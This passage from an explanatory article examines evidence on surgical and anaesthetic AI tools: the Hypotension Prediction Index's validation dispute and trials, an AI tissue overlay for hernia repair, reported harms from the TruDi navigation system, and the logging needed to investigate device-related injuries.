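The trial found no benefit, though the confidence interval for kidney injury ran from a 46% reduction to a 49% increase. Several of the researchers had received fees from Edwards, but the company played no part in the trial, and a null result would not favour it.

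Small trials therefore support the claim that index-guided care reduces low blood pressure, while no trial here shows that it prevents complications.

### Whether the index adds to the current blood pressure

Critics argue that the index mostly restates a number already on the monitor. Their argument starts with how its developers, Hatib and colleagues, selected their data. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* gives the original results as 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity 15 minutes before an episode, and 92% for both at 5 minutes. But the developers defined hypotension as a pressure below 65 mmHg and its absence as a pressure above 75 mmHg, which left out the pressures in between.

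Suppose an alarm sounds whenever blood pressure is below 75. In an invented test set, 100 periods end in hypotension, and the pressure is already below 75 at the start of 90 of them. In the other 700 periods, the pressure stays above 75. The alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 100%. If the test set also included 200 periods in which the pressure hovers around 70 without ever falling below 65, the alarm would sound in all of them. Its specificity would drop to 78%, and only 90 of its 290 alarms (31%) would come before hypotension.

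*The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor* (2024) argues that this selection may have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from the current pressure. It calls for makers and researchers to revalidate the index or redevelop it completely. In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues compared the index with a simple pressure threshold in surgical patients and found the two equally effective.

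Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), a group that included Feras Hatib, replied to the criticism in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. The original validation started from known episodes of hypotension and looked back at the index some minutes earlier. Davies and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier studies forwards as well, starting from the index and checking whether hypotension followed. They concluded that the index still predicted hypotension well, with a score similar to that from the original method.

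This answers the objection to the backward method, but a threshold may also score well, so a high score doesn't show that the index is better. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on measures that are more useful because an anaesthetist would notice a difference in any of them: the time from alert to episode, the share of alerts followed by an episode, and the share of episodes without an alert.

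It would be better still to randomly assign patients to the index or to an ordinary alarm set at about 72 mmHg, with the same treatment rules for both. If both groups did equally well, hospitals could change an alarm setting instead of buying software. The alarm would have to be set above the dangerous level. In a randomised trial of 1,598 patients, extra alarms for a systolic pressure below 80 mmHg did not reduce hypotension, perhaps because they sounded only after the pressure had fallen.

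Both kinds of alarm can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of aortic surgery, patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure. A trial that measures only time below 65 mmHg would not detect this harm.

### Why a trial may find no benefit

A null result can have at least four explanations, each with a different remedy. Process data (records of what happened between the device's output and the patient's outcome) can help distinguish them.

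| Explanation | Pattern in the data | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction was poor | Pressure often stays normal after an alarm without treatment, or falls with no alarm | Alarms on a hidden monitor in the control group |
| Clinicians ignored the warning | Alarm, no treatment, then hypotension | Time of every alarm and every dose |
| The treatment didn't work | Prompt treatment, but the pressure still falls, or the pressure holds and complications don't change | Doses, continuous blood pressure and complications |
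| The outcome was too rare | Less hypotension, but a wide confidence interval for complications | Number of events in each group |

Hiding the monitor from anaesthetists in the control group makes it easier to tell whether its alarms are correct. If an anaesthetist treats a patient after an alarm and the blood pressure stays normal, it is unclear whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. In the control group, nobody responds to the alarm, but some anaesthetists will treat the patient for other reasons, so a few correct predictions will still look like false alarms.

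Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues' trial can't distinguish between most of these explanations, because it recorded neither blood pressure during surgery nor how closely anaesthetists followed the rules. Anaesthetists gave drugs to support blood pressure to 89.1% of index-guided patients and 76.9% of control patients, so they probably didn't ignore the index altogether. But these figures don't show whether they gave the drugs in time or to the right patients. The control group also had good care, with 46% of patients on monitors that track the heart's output.

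The rarity of kidney injury is also part of the explanation. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but only 7% of the control group had kidney injury. With 917 patients, the trial had about a two-in-three chance of detecting even a halving of that rate. Detecting a one-quarter reduction would take about 2,900 patients in each arm.

A reduction of a quarter may also be optimistic, because some of the benefit is lost at each step from prediction to outcome. Suppose the index predicts 80% of episodes in time, anaesthetists act on half of those warnings, treatment prevents 60% of the episodes they act on, and low pressure causes 30% of kidney injuries. The system would then prevent 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 7%, of kidney injuries, lowering the rate from 7.0% to 6.5%. A trial would need nearly 39,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.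 If anaesthetists acted on every warning, the benefit would double without any change to the algorithm.

Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance*, tested the feasibility of alerts meant to help clinicians follow the treatment rules more closely. Such alerts could help if the problem is that clinicians ignore warnings or find them confusing, but they would do little if low blood pressure causes few of the injuries.

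The number of injuries caused by low blood pressure is the least certain estimate in the chain. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients*, an analysis of a European registry, found more kidney injury in patients who had low pressure during surgery, even after adjusting for age, illness and other risks. But patients already frail before surgery may be prone to both. The 65 mmHg threshold may also be wrong for some patients. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues point to an earlier trial, INPRESS, in which blood pressure targets tailored to each patient reduced organ damage after surgery.

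### A faster hernia repair

Evidence from live operations is scarcer for overlays. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* compares hernia repairs by one experienced surgeon in Japan before and after the hospital introduced EUREKAα in May 2025. The software coloured loose connective tissue light blue on the main screen to show the surgeon and camera assistant where to separate the layers. The surgeon did 454 repairs without it and 54 with it.

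The researchers matched 53 patients from each period on 12 characteristics, including age, weight and type of hernia. Operations averaged 38.5 minutes with the overlay and 49.2 without it (p < 0.0001). Two patients in each group had complications.

The matched patients were similar, but their operations took place in different periods. The operations without the overlay began in February 2020, so the surgeon had up to five more years of practice by the time the device was introduced. The paper acknowledges that the assistants and the hospital's routines may also have improved. Comparing the 54 assisted repairs with the 54 just before them would have reduced the effect of these changes, and plotting operative time by date would have shown whether it was already falling. Randomly assigning weeks to be with or without the overlay would control for these changes much better.

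The complication result is weak evidence about safety. With two complications in each group of 53, the overlay could have raised or lowered the complication rate by about 7 percentage points. The study also excluded emergency and repeat operations, in which scarring or swelling can make the tissue layers hardest to find.

Proof that the overlay saves ten minutes would not show that it prevents injuries. A surgeon can finish sooner by finding the right layer quickly or by checking less carefully. Missing an injury can also shorten an operation, because the team doesn't stop to repair it. In the routine bowel operation from the video trial described earlier, nobody noticed the burned ureter for two days, so the injury did not lengthen the operation. A device that distracted surgeons from injuries could therefore shorten the average operation.

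Better recognition is closer to what matters, but it may not lead to fewer injuries. A surgeon who correctly identifies an artery may still damage it with heat from a nearby instrument. Recognising an injury early may limit the harm but doesn't prevent the injury. Surgeons who trust an overlay may also cut faster or closer to dangerous structures, which could offset the benefit.

Intermediate measures are most useful when they record a step just before an injury could occur. One candidate is whether the surgeon achieves the critical view of safety before clipping anything in a gallbladder removal. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites video audits in which surgeons achieved it in only 9% to 16% of operations. A trial with about 110 operations in each arm could detect a rise from 16% to 32%, whereas detecting a halving of rare injuries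 could take nearly 12,000 in each arm. But that rise would remain an intermediate result until a registry or a very large trial showed that injuries fell too.

### Reports of harm after approval

Some harms appear only after surgeons have used a device on thousands of patients. The TruDi Navigation System uses machine learning to help ear, nose and throat surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. According to The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports linking the device's AI to at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

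Many of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after injuries to major arteries, and at least one of them has claimed in a lawsuit that the AI misled the surgeon. Reuters notes that the FDA's reports are not intended to determine what caused an injury.

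A count of reports also lacks a denominator, the number of operations in which surgeons used the device. Suppose a navigation system without AI has 10 reports from 5,000 operations. Its maker adds AI, sales grow, and the new version has 100 reports from 50,000 operations. The number of reports has risen tenfold, but the rate is still 2 per 1,000 operations.

Even a real rise in the rate of reports could have causes other than the device. Hospitals may report more problems after news coverage or lawsuits, and several reports may describe the same event. Surgeons may also start using a new version in more difficult operations. But staff may not report an error they caught in time or never linked to the device, so a low count doesn't prove a device is safe.

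Navigation can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If the patient's head moves relative to the tracking equipment, the screen will show the wrong position however good the algorithm is. Investigators can therefore use reports of harm to decide where to look, but not to determine how many injuries the AI caused.

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than individual reports because they lead to a correction or a withdrawal. The Week also describes a study in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. At least 43% of the recalls came within 12 months of authorisation, which suggests that the authorisation process may miss faults that appear early in use.

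A rapidly growing market raises that percentage even if the risk stays constant, because a device authorised 14 months ago has had little time for a later recall. Recalls per device per year, calculated separately for the first year and later years, would be a fairer test. The 182 recalls are not a count of injuries, because a recall can correct a fault before it harms anyone, and the study covers AI devices throughout medicine, not only those used in surgery.

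### Records that would let investigators find the cause

If a surgeon injures the carotid artery while using a navigation system in a sinus operation, the investigator needs to know what the screen showed at that moment, where the instrument actually was and what the surgeon did next. Video and a scan taken after the operation may show roughly where the instrument was. The likely explanation then depends on what the navigation system's logs recorded.

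| What the screen showed | What the surgeon did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong position, with nothing else in view to contradict it | Moved the instrument forward | Device error |
| A wrong position, although the camera view showed the artery nearby | Moved the instrument forward | Device error, then failed recognition |
| The correct position, next to the artery | Moved the instrument forward | The surgeon missed or disregarded a correct output |
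| A correct position, but two seconds late | Moved the instrument forward before the screen changed | Display delay |

The log should record both what the algorithm calculated and the picture on the screen, because the display may have lagged, frozen or been off. It should also include the data that went into the device and any error messages. To capture the clinician's response, it should record instrument movements, drug doses, silenced alarms and any switch to manual control.

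All these records must be timed to the same clock. If the navigation system's clock runs two seconds behind the video recorder's, a warning that appeared one second after the injury will seem to have come one second before it. Mascagni and colleagues call for hospitals to capture video, sound, robot movements, device logs, anaesthesia records and the patient's vital signs in sync.

The log also has to record the software version and settings, because the maker may update the software between the injury and the investigation, and the new version may give a different output for the same data. If the maker keeps the old version, investigators can run the original data through it to check whether the error recurs. They can then test the same case on the version from before AI was added, which would help show whether the AI was responsible.

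Logs can't show why a surgeon ignored a correct position or followed a wrong one. Investigators should interview the surgeon soon after the operation and before revealing the log's contents, because knowing them can change what the surgeon remembers noticing.

Hospitals should also keep logs from uneventful operations. Mascagni and colleagues cite a study of operating-room recordings that found a median of 20 errors per operation, so an investigator who looks only at operations with injuries will nearly always find some mistake to blame. Suppose the displayed position was more than 3 mm off in 6 of 10 operations with an artery injury. If it was also that far off in 60 of 100 similar operations without an injury, the display error probably doesn't explain why some patients were injured and others weren't. If it was that far off in only 5 of those 100, there is strong reason to suspect the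 device.

Clinicians, hospitals and device makers may have reason to worry about what such records would reveal. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* notes that liability for an injury may extend beyond the surgeon to developers, for a defective design or a failure to warn, and to hospitals, for negligent implementation or oversight. The paper recommends monitoring performance continuously and having a set procedure for responding to incidents. Hospitals could agree in advance who may see the logs and how long to keep them. They could also publish the number of operations done with each software version so that investigators can calculate the rate of reports per operation.
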